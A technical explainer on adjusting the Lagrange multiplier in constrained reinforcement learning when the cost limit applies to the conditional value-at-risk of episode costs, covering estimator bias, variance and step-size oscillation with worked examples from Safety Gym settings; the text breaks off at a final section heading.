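# Updating the Lagrange multiplier from noisy CVaR estimates in constrained reinforcement learning

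## What the multiplier does, and what changes when the limit is on the worst episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring more numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also tracks a cost, which counts harm such as collisions, and sets a limit on it. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and to adjust the size of that penalty during training. The penalty per unit of cost is a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The standard methods compare the limit with the average cost of an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. A stricter requirement limits the average cost of only the worst episodes, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). The rule that adjusts λ then uses data from far fewer episodes.

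### A limit instead of a fixed penalty

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The constrained version adds a safety cost for each step and a limit d. Let C be the episode cost (the sum of the safety costs in one episode), J the policy's average total reward and J_C its average episode cost. The problem is to find the policy with the highest J among those with J_C ≤ d.

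A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons against this. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the same work, uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine, which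 is the multiplier, until the car meets that rate.

### The integral update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for improving a policy. In each iteration, it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates how much better each action turned out than the policy's average in that state (the action's advantage), and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A clipping rule removes the gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20 percent, so the new policy stays close to the one that produced the data.

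PPO-Lagrangian puts the constraint into the objective:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ (J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters. Training changes θ to raise L and changes λ to lower it. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so lowering L means raising λ whenever the cost is over the limit. If Ĵ_C is the average episode cost in the batch and K_I is a step size, the rule is

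λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (Ĵ_C − d)).

This is the integral update. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus K_I times the sum of all past violations. It therefore keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit, even if the cost is already falling. The update takes the maximum with zero because a negative λ would reward the agent for increasing the cost.

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01 and λ is currently 0.40. PPO runs 30 episodes with a total cost of 930, so Ĵ_C is 31, the violation is 6, and λ rises by 0.06 to 0.46. PPO then scores each action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. Suppose a shortcut across a hazard has a reward advantage of 0.50 and a cost advantage of 1.20. With λ at 0.40, its score was 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02, and PPO would have made the shortcut slightly more likely. With λ at 0.46, the score is 0.50 − 0.552 = −0.052, and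 PPO makes it less likely. If the next batch averages 22, λ falls to 0.43. If λ had been only 0.02 and the batch had averaged 20, the sum would have been −0.03, the maximum with zero would have set λ to zero, and PPO would have trained on reward alone.

Implementations differ in ways that matter when copying a step size from one to another. In the documentation of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the text of the page *Lagrangian Methods* places the multiplier step after the policy updates, but the code outline on the same page places it before them. The order determines whether the policy responds to a violation in the same iteration or in the next. The optimizer matters more. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a learning rate of 0.035 for λ and a starting value of 0.001. This rate is not a value of K_I, because it is applied through Adam,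 an optimizer that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first iteration, Adam moves λ by about 0.035 whether the violation is 6 or 60, while the plain rule with K_I = 0.035 would move it by 0.21 or 2.1.

### From the average to the worst episodes

Two policies can have the same average cost but very different costs in their worst episodes. The table gives ten illustrative episodes for each of two policies. The tail fraction ε is 0.2, so the tail is each policy's worst two episodes.

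| Policy | Episode costs, sorted | Average | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20, 22, 22, 24, 24, 24, 25, 25, 26, 28 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| Erratic | 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 45, 80 | 24 | 30 | 62.5 |

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the episode cost that the policy exceeds with probability ε. For the erratic policy, any number from 30 up to just under 45 fits this definition, and by convention the VaR is the smallest, 30. CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, which for the erratic policy is (45 + 80)/2 = 62.5. With a limit of 25 on the average cost, both policies have a violation of −1, so λ changes by the same amount. If the limit is instead 40 on the CVaR, the steady policy is 13 below the limit and the erratic policy is 22.5 above it.

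VaR does not reflect how large the costs beyond the threshold are. If the worst episode had cost 800 instead of 80, the VaR would still be 30, but the CVaR would rise to 422.5. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) consider limits on both VaR and CVaR, and cite this insensitivity as a reason for using CVaR.

The tail does not always contain a whole number of episodes. With ε = 0.15 and ten episodes, it contains one and a half. The worst episode then counts fully and the next one counts by half, so the CVaR estimate is (80 + 0.5 × 45)/1.5 = 68.3. The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this by saying that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the VaR. Rounding 1.5 down to 1 would give 80 for the same batch, and rounding it up to 2 would give 62.5.

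### The threshold as a third quantity

Averaging the worst episodes requires knowing where the tail begins, and that point moves every time the policy changes. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula deals with this by treating the start of the tail as a free variable η:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / ε }.

The term (C − η)⁺ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds η, or zero if it does not. For the erratic policy, η = 20 gives excesses of 5, 10, 25 and 60. Their mean over all ten episodes is 10, so the result is 20 + 10/0.2 = 70. The result is 30 + 6.5/0.2 = 62.5 at η = 30, 62.5 at η = 45, and 70 at η = 60. Raising η by one unit adds one to the first term and subtracts P(C > η)/ε from the second. These changes cancel when exactly a fraction ε of the episodes cost more than η, which is why the η that minimizes the sum is the VaR.

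The gain is that for a fixed η the expression is an ordinary expectation, and an algorithm can estimate its gradient from sampled episodes much as it does for an average cost. The price is one more quantity to learn. Chow and colleagues build their Lagrangian on the formula. They minimise a cost where PPO maximises a reward, and they write ν for the threshold, β for the limit and α for the confidence level, which equals 1 − ε. (Anyone who enters 0.05 as their α will average the worst 95 percent of episodes.) In the notation used here, their problem is

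min over λ ≥ 0 of max over θ and η of J(θ) − λ ( η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε − d ).

Their trajectory-based algorithm updates all three quantities from the same batch of N episodes. The erratic policy's ten episodes again serve as an example, with d = 40, η = 30 and λ = 0.40.

- **Threshold.** The algorithm compares the share of episodes at or above η with ε. Three of ten is more than 0.2, so η rises, by step size × λ × (0.3/0.2 − 1). With a step size of 10 it moves to 32. If the next batch had the same costs, two of ten would lie above it and η would stay put.
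- **Policy.** The reward part of the gradient uses every episode. The cost part uses only episodes beyond η, weighted by their excess: 15 for the episode that cost 45, and 50 for the one that cost 80. The other eight contribute nothing to it.
- **Multiplier.** The constraint signal is 30 + 6.5/0.2 = 62.5 and the violation is 22.5. With K_I = 0.01, λ rises from 0.40 to 0.625.

The updates to the threshold η and to the cost part of the policy are both multiplied by λ, so at λ = 0 the threshold stops updating even as the policy changes. A stale threshold can only bias the constraint signal upward, because CVaR is the minimum over all thresholds. An implementation can avoid storing η by sorting each batch and averaging its worst εN episodes, which amounts to choosing the best η for each batch.

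Under a CVaR limit, the best action can also depend on how much cost the agent has already run up in the episode. Chow and colleagues therefore add a running account of the cost to the state in their actor-critic algorithms, which update during an episode instead of after a batch. Reusing PPO's policy network unchanged leaves this input out.

Set beside the average-cost version, the multiplier rule itself has hardly changed:

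λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (estimated CVaR − d)).

Chow and colleagues also cap λ from above. They prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if the step sizes shrink on suitable schedules, with η changing fastest and λ slowest.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments on such updates use Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues introduced, or its successor Safety-Gymnasium. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot crosses an area to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robots are the wheeled Car, the four-legged Doggo and Point, which moves in a plane. The area contains hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. In the benchmark tasks, each step has a cost of 1 if it includes an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the usual limit of 25 allows unsafe interactions in 2.5 percent of steps. The layout is randomized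 at the start of each episode, so the same policy can have a low cost in one episode and a high cost in the next.

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite on a maintained version of its physics engine and added robots (a racing car and an ant), tasks with speed limits, and a library of 16 algorithms. Both benchmarks limit average cost, though Ray and colleagues mention CVaR as a possible extension of the framework.

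The Lagrangian approach works reasonably well when the limit is on average cost. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess over the limit to 2.6 percent of what unconstrained PPO produced, but also lost about three quarters of the reward. However, Ji and colleagues observed wider swings around the limit with PPO-Lagrangian than with constrained policy optimization, a method that recomputes the penalty from scratch at every update, and pronounced oscillation in the navigation tasks, where layouts vary most. With a limit of 25, their PPO-Lagrangian agents finished at an average cost of 37.6 on the Goal task with the Point robot and 9.8 with the Car robot.

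### How few episodes the tail contains

Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps (30 episodes) per iteration for Point and Car, and 60,000 steps (60 episodes) for Doggo. Ji and colleagues use a default batch of 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of the same length. With ε = 0.05, the tails of these batches contain 1.5, 3 and 1 episodes, respectively.

A single episode in the tail therefore has far more influence on λ. If its cost changes by some amount, the batch average shifts by 1/N of that amount and the CVaR estimate by 1/(εN), which is 20 times as much at ε = 0.05. Suppose the policy is unchanged, but the worst of 20 episodes costs 140 instead of 80 because the robot started in an awkward layout. The average rises by 3 and the CVaR estimate by 60. At K_I = 0.01, this adds 0.03 to λ under an average-cost limit and 0.60 under a CVaR limit, which is more than the whole value of λ in the earlier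 example.

There is some reason to expect that an update rule tuned for average cost can be reused when its constraint signal is a CVaR estimate. The sign of the correction, the floor at zero and the condition for coming to rest are all the same, and the convergence proof covers this rule. But the proof assumes step sizes that shrink toward zero, and practitioners commonly keep K_I fixed at a value that suited a much less noisy signal. OmniSafe's developers already warn of overshoot and sensitivity to the step size with average costs. Dividing K_I by 20 would bring the effect of one bad episode back to its old size, but it would also slow the response to real violations by the same factor. At K_I = 0.0005, λ would need 20 iterations at a steady excess of 6 to gain the 0.06 it previously gained in one.

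## Measuring the tail cost from a training batch

The variation in the CVaR estimate between batches from the same policy depends on the number of episodes, the tail fraction and the shape of the cost distribution. The estimate is also biased, and the direction of the bias depends on how the algorithm chooses the threshold η.

### Computing the estimate

An implementation first sorts the N episode costs from highest to lowest, C₁ ≥ C₂ ≥ … ≥ C_N. It then splits εN into a whole number k and a remainder r, and computes

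estimated CVaR = (C₁ + … + C_k + r C_{k+1}) / (εN).

With 30 episodes and ε = 0.05, εN is 1.5, so the worst episode has a weight of 2/3 and the second worst a weight of 1/3. With 20 or fewer episodes, the estimate is the worst cost. With 10 episodes, for example, k is 0 and r is 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.5 C₁/0.5 = C₁. The worst of 10 episodes represents roughly the worst 10 percent of outcomes, not the worst 5 percent, so the estimate from a batch this small tends to be far too low.

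### The variance formula

Suppose first that the designer knows the policy's true VaR and uses it as the threshold. The Rockafellar–Uryasev estimate is then

VaR + (1/(εN)) × the sum of (C_i − VaR)⁺ over the batch.

Only the sum is random, and its N terms are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

Var[(C − VaR)⁺] / (ε²N).

In practice the threshold comes from the same batch. Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that this makes little difference to the variance in large batches, because the expression is flat around its minimum, so a small error in η barely changes it. Bartl and Eckstein (2024) state the corresponding limit theorem in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (expected shortfall is another name for CVaR). As N grows, the error multiplied by √N approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance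 Var[(C − VaR)⁺]/ε².

A second way of writing the formula makes it easier to interpret. Let m be the average amount by which tail episodes exceed the VaR, and let s² be the variance of the costs within the tail. The variance of the estimate then equals

(s² + (1 − ε) m²) / (εN).

The first term reflects how much tail episodes differ from each other, and the second reflects random variation in how many episodes land in the tail. At ε = 0.05, a batch of 20 episodes has none beyond the true VaR 36 percent of the time, exactly one 38 percent of the time, and two or more 26 percent of the time. Both terms are divided by εN, whereas the variance of an average cost is divided by N.

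### An example with exponential costs

In an illustrative model, a policy's episode cost has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so most episodes have low costs and a few have high ones. The figures here are calculated, not taken from training runs. The probability that an episode costs more than x is e^(−x/10). With ε = 0.05, the VaR is 10 ln 20, or 29.96. In this distribution, costs above any given threshold exceed it by 10 on average, so the true CVaR is 39.96, or about 40.

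In a batch of 20 episodes, the CVaR estimate is the cost of the worst one. Its mean is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20), or 36.0, and its standard deviation is 10 × √(1 + 1/4 + … + 1/400), or 12.6. The batch's average cost has a standard deviation of 10/√20, or 2.2. The large-sample formula comes reasonably close even here. With s² = 100 and m = 10, it gives a variance of 195 and a standard deviation of 14.0, about a tenth too high. In *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, Manistre and Hancock (2005) likewise report that their simple large-sample variance formula works well in finite samples. (CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is the actuarial name for CVaR.)

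| Episodes N | Tail episodes εN | Mean of CVaR estimate (true value 40.0) | Standard deviation of CVaR estimate | Standard deviation of average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 29.3 | 12.4 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 36.0 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 36.6 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 3 | 38.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 10 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 780 | 39 | 39.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The rows for 30 and 60 episodes match the Safety Gym batch sizes, which are 30 for the Point and Car robots and 60 for Doggo. The last row shows how many episodes it would take to remove the extra noise just by enlarging the batch. Making the CVaR estimate as steady as the average cost of 20 episodes would take 780 episodes per iteration, 39 times as many.

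The difference in noise is smaller when measured relative to the limits. Suppose the limit is 10 on the average cost or 40 on the CVaR, so that the policy is exactly at the limit in either case. The standard deviation is then 0.22 of the limit for the average cost and 0.32 for the CVaR, which makes the CVaR estimate only 1.4 times as noisy in relative terms, compared with 5.6 times in absolute terms.

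The relative comparison is the better guide to how much information a batch contains. If every episode's cost rose by 10 percent, the average cost would rise by 1 and the CVaR by 4, so the CVaR estimate has a larger change as well as more noise. Averaging over about 20 batches would make the rise in average cost twice its standard error, and the rise in CVaR would take about 40. The absolute comparison matters for the integral update, which uses the raw violation. A designer who reuses K_I from an average-cost limit without rescaling it gets 5.6 times as much noise in the updates.

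The errors are also lopsided. In the example, 69 percent of 20-episode batches give an estimate below the true CVaR, while one batch in ten gives an estimate above 52. Errors in estimating the average cost are much more balanced, with about 53 percent of batches giving an estimate below the true value.

### Why the sorted estimate is too low on average

The shortfall of 4 in the example comes from how sorting chooses η, not from the exponential distribution. If η were fixed at the true VaR, the estimate would be correct on average. Sorting instead uses the η that minimizes the estimate on that batch, so the result is never higher than the value at the true VaR and is usually lower, which makes its average too low.

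The erratic policy from the previous section, whose ten episodes have a CVaR of 62.5 at ε = 0.2, shows the effect. Its three worst episodes cost 80, 45 and 30. Splitting the ten episodes at random into two batches of five gives each batch one tail episode. If 80 and 45 fall in different batches, the two estimates average 62.5. If they fall in the same batch, which happens four times in nine, the 45 drops out of the tail and the other batch's tail episode costs 30 or less, so the two estimates average at most 55.

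Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, use the general version of this fact. The CVaR of pooled outcomes is at least as high as the average of the separate groups' CVaRs, and the two are equal only if a single threshold suits every group. They study decisions learned from data, such as order quantities fitted to past sales, but the inequality also applies to batches of episodes. Pooling costs before sorting therefore gives a different answer from averaging the batches' estimates. In the exponential example, three batches of 20 episodes have estimates that average 36.0, while the 60 pooled episodes have an expected estimate of 38.5.

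Actuaries have measured this bias because insurers estimate tail losses from slow simulations. *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures* (Kim and Hardy, 2007) shows that the estimate is always biased downward for continuous losses. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bias is −(1 − ε)/(2(N + 1)). With 20 samples and ε = 0.05, the estimate is on average 0.023 below the true CVaR of 0.975. That is an error of 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for exponential costs. A hard ceiling on the cost therefore reduces the relative bias if the policy's bad episodes come near the ceiling.

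Kim and Hardy also simulated 10,000 samples of 200 losses with ε = 0.01, so the tail of each sample held two losses. They used two models of the loss on a stock option and one heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. The estimates were 4 to 6 percent too low on average, with standard deviations of 12 to 15 percent of the true value for the options and 32 percent for the Pareto. At ε = 0.05, increasing the sample from 200 to 1,000 losses cut the bias in the first option model from 2.7 to 0.5 percent and the standard deviation from 16.9 to 7.4 percent. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/N and the noise as 1/√N, so the bias matters most in the small batches that reinforcement learning uses.

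*A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* (2009) proves that no CVaR estimator can be unbiased without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Russo and Shyamalkumar (2010), in *Bounds for the bias of the empirical CTE*, identify which distributions in some large classes produce the largest bias. Kim and Hardy tested a bootstrap correction, which treats the batch as if it were the whole population. It draws new batches of N episodes from the recorded ones, with replacement, and averages their CVaR estimates. The gap between that average and the original estimate indicates the bias, and the method adds this gap to the original estimate.

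In the first option model, with 200 losses and ε = 0.05, the correction removed the bias but raised the standard deviation from 16.9 to 17.3 percent, and the overall error rose slightly. The standard deviation increases more when the tail contains a single episode. In the exponential example with 20 episodes, the correction raised the mean estimate from 36.0 to 40.3 and the standard deviation from 12.6 to 15.9. A designer may still prefer the correction, because noise partly cancels over many updates of λ and bias does not.

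*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) points out a related problem in the policy update. A batch's own quantile is a biased estimate of the VaR, so a CVaR gradient that uses it is also biased, although the bias disappears as the batch grows.

### Why a lagging threshold makes the estimate too high

An algorithm that stores η between iterations, like the one by Chow and colleagues, has the opposite error, because a stale η can only raise the average estimate. In the exponential example, the average estimate at a fixed η is η + 200 e^(−η/10), which is 47.1 at η = 20, 41.4 at η = 25, 40.0 at η = 30, and 43.7 at η = 40.

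A threshold η of 20 would be correct for a policy with an average cost of 6.7. If the policy's costs grew by half before η moved, the constraint signal would average 47 when the true CVaR was 40. If costs had instead fallen to the same level from an average of 13.4, η would still be near 40 and the signal would average about 44, which is also too high.

A threshold that is too low also adds noise, because more episodes contribute to the sum, each with its full excess over the threshold. With 20 episodes, the standard deviation of the estimate is 22.5 at η = 20, 14.0 at the true VaR and 8.5 at η = 40. The low standard deviation at η = 40 is less useful than it looks, because in 69 percent of batches no episode costs more than 40 and the estimate is exactly 40 regardless of what the episodes cost.

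This upward error can appear even when the threshold is only slightly out of date. Suppose the policy stays the same and the algorithm sets η to the VaR estimate from the previous batch of 20, which is that batch's second-highest cost. The average of this threshold is within about 4 units of the true VaR, but the threshold varies a lot between batches, and an error in either direction raises the expected CVaR estimate. The mean estimate is 45.0, which is 5 too high, whereas choosing the threshold from the current batch makes the estimate 4 too low.

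The constraint signal therefore depends on whether the code computes it before or after updating η on the same batch. Updating η first makes the two errors partly offset each other, while computing the signal first leaves only the upward error. When two implementations produce different values of λ, checking this order first can avoid wrongly attributing the difference to the update rule.

### Where the variance formula breaks down

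The formula is an approximation for large N, and Bartl and Eckstein describe two cases in which it can be misleading. The first is when the losses have a heavy tail. They ran a million simulations, each drawing 3,250 losses from a Pareto distribution whose variance is only just finite. With ε = 0.1, each tail contained 325 losses, yet the worst estimate was off by more than 1,000 percent, an error that would essentially never occur under a normal approximation.

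Safety Gym costs cannot be that extreme, since an episode of 1,000 steps has a total cost of at most 1,000, but that is still 25 times a limit of 40. If the robot spent one whole episode stuck in a hazard zone, the CVaR estimate from a batch of 20 episodes would rise to 1,000.

The second problem is a gap in the cost distribution near the VaR. Bartl and Eckstein show that the typical error has an additional term proportional to L/N, where L measures how fast the VaR changes as the tail fraction changes. L is large when few episodes have costs near the VaR. Suppose 95 percent of episodes cost less than 20 and the other 5 percent, in which the robot gets stuck, cost more than 300. A batch of 20 contains no stuck episode 36 percent of the time. The estimate is then below 20, and otherwise it is above 300, so a standard deviation describes it poorly.

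Bartl and Eckstein propose a more robust estimator. It splits the data into blocks, computes the CVaR of each block, and clips the overall estimate to a range around the middle of the block values. In the Pareto simulations, its worst error was 45 percent. However, the constants in their proof imply a minimum of about 100,000 episodes at ε = 0.05. They expect better constants are possible, but the method needs many blocks, each with its own tail, and a batch of 20 leaves very few episodes for each block.

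Another approach is a guarantee that holds at any sample size for all costs within a known range. Brown proved two such bounds in 2007, one for each direction of error, and *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) restates them. For costs between a and b, the probability that the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by more than

(b − a) √(5 ln(3/δ) / (εN))

is at most δ. With costs from 0 to 1,000, 20 episodes, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 4,500, which exceeds the largest possible cost. Reducing it to 10 would take about 4.1 million episodes.

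Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derive a lower bound on the CVaR that is always tighter than Brown's and an upper bound that was tighter in most of their experiments. The bound in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018), for costs between 0 and 1, is of order √(ln(N/δ)/(ε²N)), so halving ε doubles the margin, compared with an increase of about 40 percent in Brown's bound above. For heavy tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) analyses an estimator that excludes costs above a truncation level, which would discard the episodes that a safety constraint is meant to catch.

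Bounds of this kind have to hold for every distribution in the range, including those with very rare but large costs. They are useful for proofs, but at training batch sizes they are too loose to serve as error bars on the CVaR estimate used to update λ. Running a fixed policy for several hundred episodes and repeatedly drawing batches from them would give a more realistic estimate of the error.

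### Noise relative to the violation

Since λ responds to the violation, Tangri and Calliess study the relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true violation (or of the slack, if the policy is below the limit). They prove that the relative variance for CVaR grows in proportion to 1/(εN) as the tail fraction ε shrinks. In the exponential example with 20 episodes and a limit of 30, the violation is 10 and the relative variance is 195/100 = 1.95. If ε fell to 0.01 and the limit moved to keep the violation at 10, the relative variance would be about 10.

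The result depends on several assumptions:

- Episode costs are non-negative, and the limit and the VaR are positive.
- No single cost at the VaR has a positive probability of its own.
- The mean squared excess over the VaR stays within a fixed multiple of the squared mean excess as ε shrinks.
- The violation or slack stays in proportion to m, the gap between CVaR and VaR.
- The estimator uses the true VaR as its threshold and does not use a critic (a learned predictor of future cost).

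The growth in relative variance depends on the assumption about m. Tangri and Calliess give the counterexample of costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. As ε shrinks, the tail becomes a narrow strip just below 1, so costs within it hardly vary, and the relative variance falls toward zero if the slack stays fixed. The gradient used to reduce the policy's tail cost, however, has a relative variance of at least (1 − ε)/(εN) for every policy. With 20 episodes at ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.95, so the noise in the gradient is about as large as the gradient itself, or larger.

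Tangri and Calliess checked the scaling on IcyLake, a four-by-four grid in which the agent walks to a goal and pays a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. Across 30 random seeds, the relative variance of both the CVaR constraint and its gradient rose as ε fell, while that of an alternative based on the mean and variance of all episode costs stayed flat. The pattern appeared even outside the conditions of the proof, since the CVaR method used a learned cost distribution and the gradients relied on a critic. IcyLake costs are also whole numbers, so an episode's cost can equal the VaR with positive probability, which the proof rules out. However, this is one small environment, and the CVaR method tested does not adjust λ with an integral update, so for PPO-Lagrangian the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than its exact rate.

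Tangri and Calliess also warn that, for any estimator, relative variance grows without bound as the violation approaches zero. With a limit of 30 in the exponential example, the large-sample standard deviation of 14.0 is 1.4 times the violation. With a limit of 39 it is about 14 times the violation, and at 40 the ratio has no finite value. The same happens with the average cost as it approaches its own limit.

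This matters because, when the constraint is active, λ must settle with the constrained cost at its limit. The 1/(εN) result describes how hard it is to detect a violation when the cost is far from the limit, as in early training. Near the limit, the useful quantity is the noise in the units that K_I multiplies. In the example, this noise is 12.6 per batch for the CVaR and 2.2 for the average cost.

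## Choosing the step size: oscillation, overshoot and the price of noise

If the step size K_I is too large, λ and the cost swing around their targets, and λ becomes noisier. If it is too small, the cost stays over the limit for longer. A CVaR estimate is noisier than an average, and a two-variable model shows how much more slowly λ must move to compensate.

### Why the integral update oscillates

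Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained the oscillation by comparing the method to a moving mass. They studied neural networks that minimize a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. In reinforcement learning, x would be the policy's parameters, f the negative of the reward and g the violation. They let x and λ change continuously instead of in steps. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the two equations with a learning rate α for λ:

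dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = α g

Differentiating the first equation with respect to time and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + α g ∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a damped oscillator. The first term is the acceleration of x. The damping term, A dx/dt, acts like friction, and its strength depends on how sharply f and g curve. The forcing term, α g ∇g, pulls x back toward the constraint, and the pull grows with the violation. The pull is zero at the limit, but x is still moving when it gets there, so it can overshoot.

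Platt and Barr define an energy for this system, which for α = 1 is half the squared speed of x plus half the squared violation. The energy falls whenever x moves, provided that A is positive definite (the friction opposes motion in every direction). If x and λ also stay bounded, x settles at a point that satisfies the constraint. The proof doesn't limit how many times x oscillates before settling. Platt and Barr note that multiplying g by a constant k changes the path to the solution but not the solution itself. As k grows, x first starts to oscillate, and then oscillates faster and takes longer to settle. Multiplying g by k has the same effect as multiplying α by k², because λ grows k times as fast and each unit of λ pushes k times as hard.

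Friction can also be absent. One of Platt and Barr's examples recovers a codeword from a noisy signal, with a linear objective and a curved constraint. The basic method oscillated without settling until they added a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation. Nobody computes A for a deep policy, so its designer can't rule this out in advance.

In the runs that Stooke and colleagues plot, the cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart because the update rule raises λ whenever the cost is over the limit. λ therefore peaks as the cost falls back to the limit.

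### A two-variable model

The following model is an illustration, with parameters chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to any training run. Let y be the amount by which the true constrained cost exceeds the limit, and let l be the amount by which λ exceeds the value that would hold the cost there. After one iteration, their new values are

y′ = (1 − a) y − b l

l′ = l + K_I (y + noise).

In each iteration, the policy removes a fraction a of the violation if λ has the right value, and each unit of excess λ lowers the cost by a further b. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, holding λ one unit too high would eventually leave the cost b/a = 10 below the limit.

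Without noise, each error is a combination of powers of the two numbers z that solve

z² − (2 − a) z + (1 − a + bK_I) = 0.

The discriminant is a² − 4bK_I. When it is negative, which here means K_I above 0.0025, the solutions are complex and the errors oscillate. The complex solutions have magnitude √(1 − a + bK_I). This exceeds 1 when bK_I exceeds a, so here each swing is larger than the last if K_I is above 0.1.

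Suppose K_I is 0.01, λ is zero, and the policy's cost has settled 20 above the limit. Meeting the limit requires a λ of 2. In the first iteration λ rises by 0.2. After 12 iterations it has passed 2, but the policy lags behind and the cost is still 11 over the limit, so λ keeps rising. It peaks at 2.68 after 24 iterations, when the cost falls to the limit. The cost continues down to a low of 3.9 below the limit at iteration 35. A full cycle takes 69 iterations, and each cycle is about 4 percent of the size of the one before. At K_I = 0.05, a cycle takes 28 iterations and is half the size of the one before.

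The order of the updates matters for large steps. In the model above, the policy responds to the old λ. If the code updates λ first and the policy uses the new value, the only change is one less iteration of delay. Oscillation then starts at almost the same step size, 0.0026, but the swings do not grow until K_I exceeds 3.8.

### Adding noise

Let the noise in the constraint signal have a standard deviation of σ, a mean of zero and no correlation between iterations. After many iterations, the variances of y and l and the covariance between them stop changing. Setting each of the three equal to its own value one iteration later gives three linear equations. The equation for the variance of l, for example, reduces to

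Cov(y, l) = −K_I (Var(y) + σ²)/2.

The covariance is negative because noise that pushes λ up later pushes the cost down. Solving all three gives

Var(y) = bK_I σ² (2 − a + bK_I) / [(a − bK_I)(4 − 2a + bK_I)].

The variance grows without bound as bK_I approaches a, the same point at which the noise-free swings stop shrinking. When bK_I is much smaller than a, the formula simplifies to

Var(y) ≈ bK_I σ² / (2a).

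The table uses the full formula with a = 0.1 and b = 1. The two noise levels, 2.2 for the average cost and 12.6 for the CVaR, come from the exponential example with 20 episodes. The second column gives the long-run time for an error to halve, or for its swings to halve in size if it oscillates.

| K_I | Iterations to halve an error | Oscillation | Jitter in cost (standard deviation), noise 2.2 | Jitter in cost (standard deviation), noise 12.6 |
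|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000031 | 2,200 | No | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 61 | No | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.0025 | 14 | Threshold | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 15 | Yes | 0.53 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 27 | Yes | 1.6 | 9.0 |

Steps above 0.0025 add jitter without correcting errors any sooner in the long run, because the extra speed goes into swings.

The variance is proportional to K_I σ², so if the noise is 5.6 times larger, the step size must be about 32 times smaller to keep the same jitter. When the step size is small, the slower part of the error shrinks by a fraction of about bK_I/a per iteration, so the correction slows down nearly in proportion to the cut in step size. Reducing K_I from 0.001 to 0.000031 keeps the jitter at 0.16 but raises the error's halving time from 61 iterations to 2,200. The standard experiments in SafePO, a companion library to OmniSafe, last 10 million environment steps for most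 robots, which is 500 iterations with batches of 20,000 steps. With the smaller step size, λ would still be far from its required value when training ended.

Matching the jitter exactly is a strict requirement, though. At K_I = 0.0025 the CVaR would vary with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is under 4 percent of a limit of 40, and many designers would accept that. The variation in λ can be a bigger problem. At K_I = 0.01 and a noise level of 12.6, λ has a standard deviation of 0.42. That is tolerable if the required value is 2, but if it is 0.4, λ would often reach zero, a floor the model leaves out.

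The model also leaves out noise in the policy update, which is considerable under a CVaR limit because the cost part of the gradient comes from the same few tail episodes. If this noise moved the cost by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 in every iteration, the cost would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.3 even at a tiny K_I. If lowering K_I brings no improvement, this noise may be the cause.

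### If CVaR responds more strongly to λ

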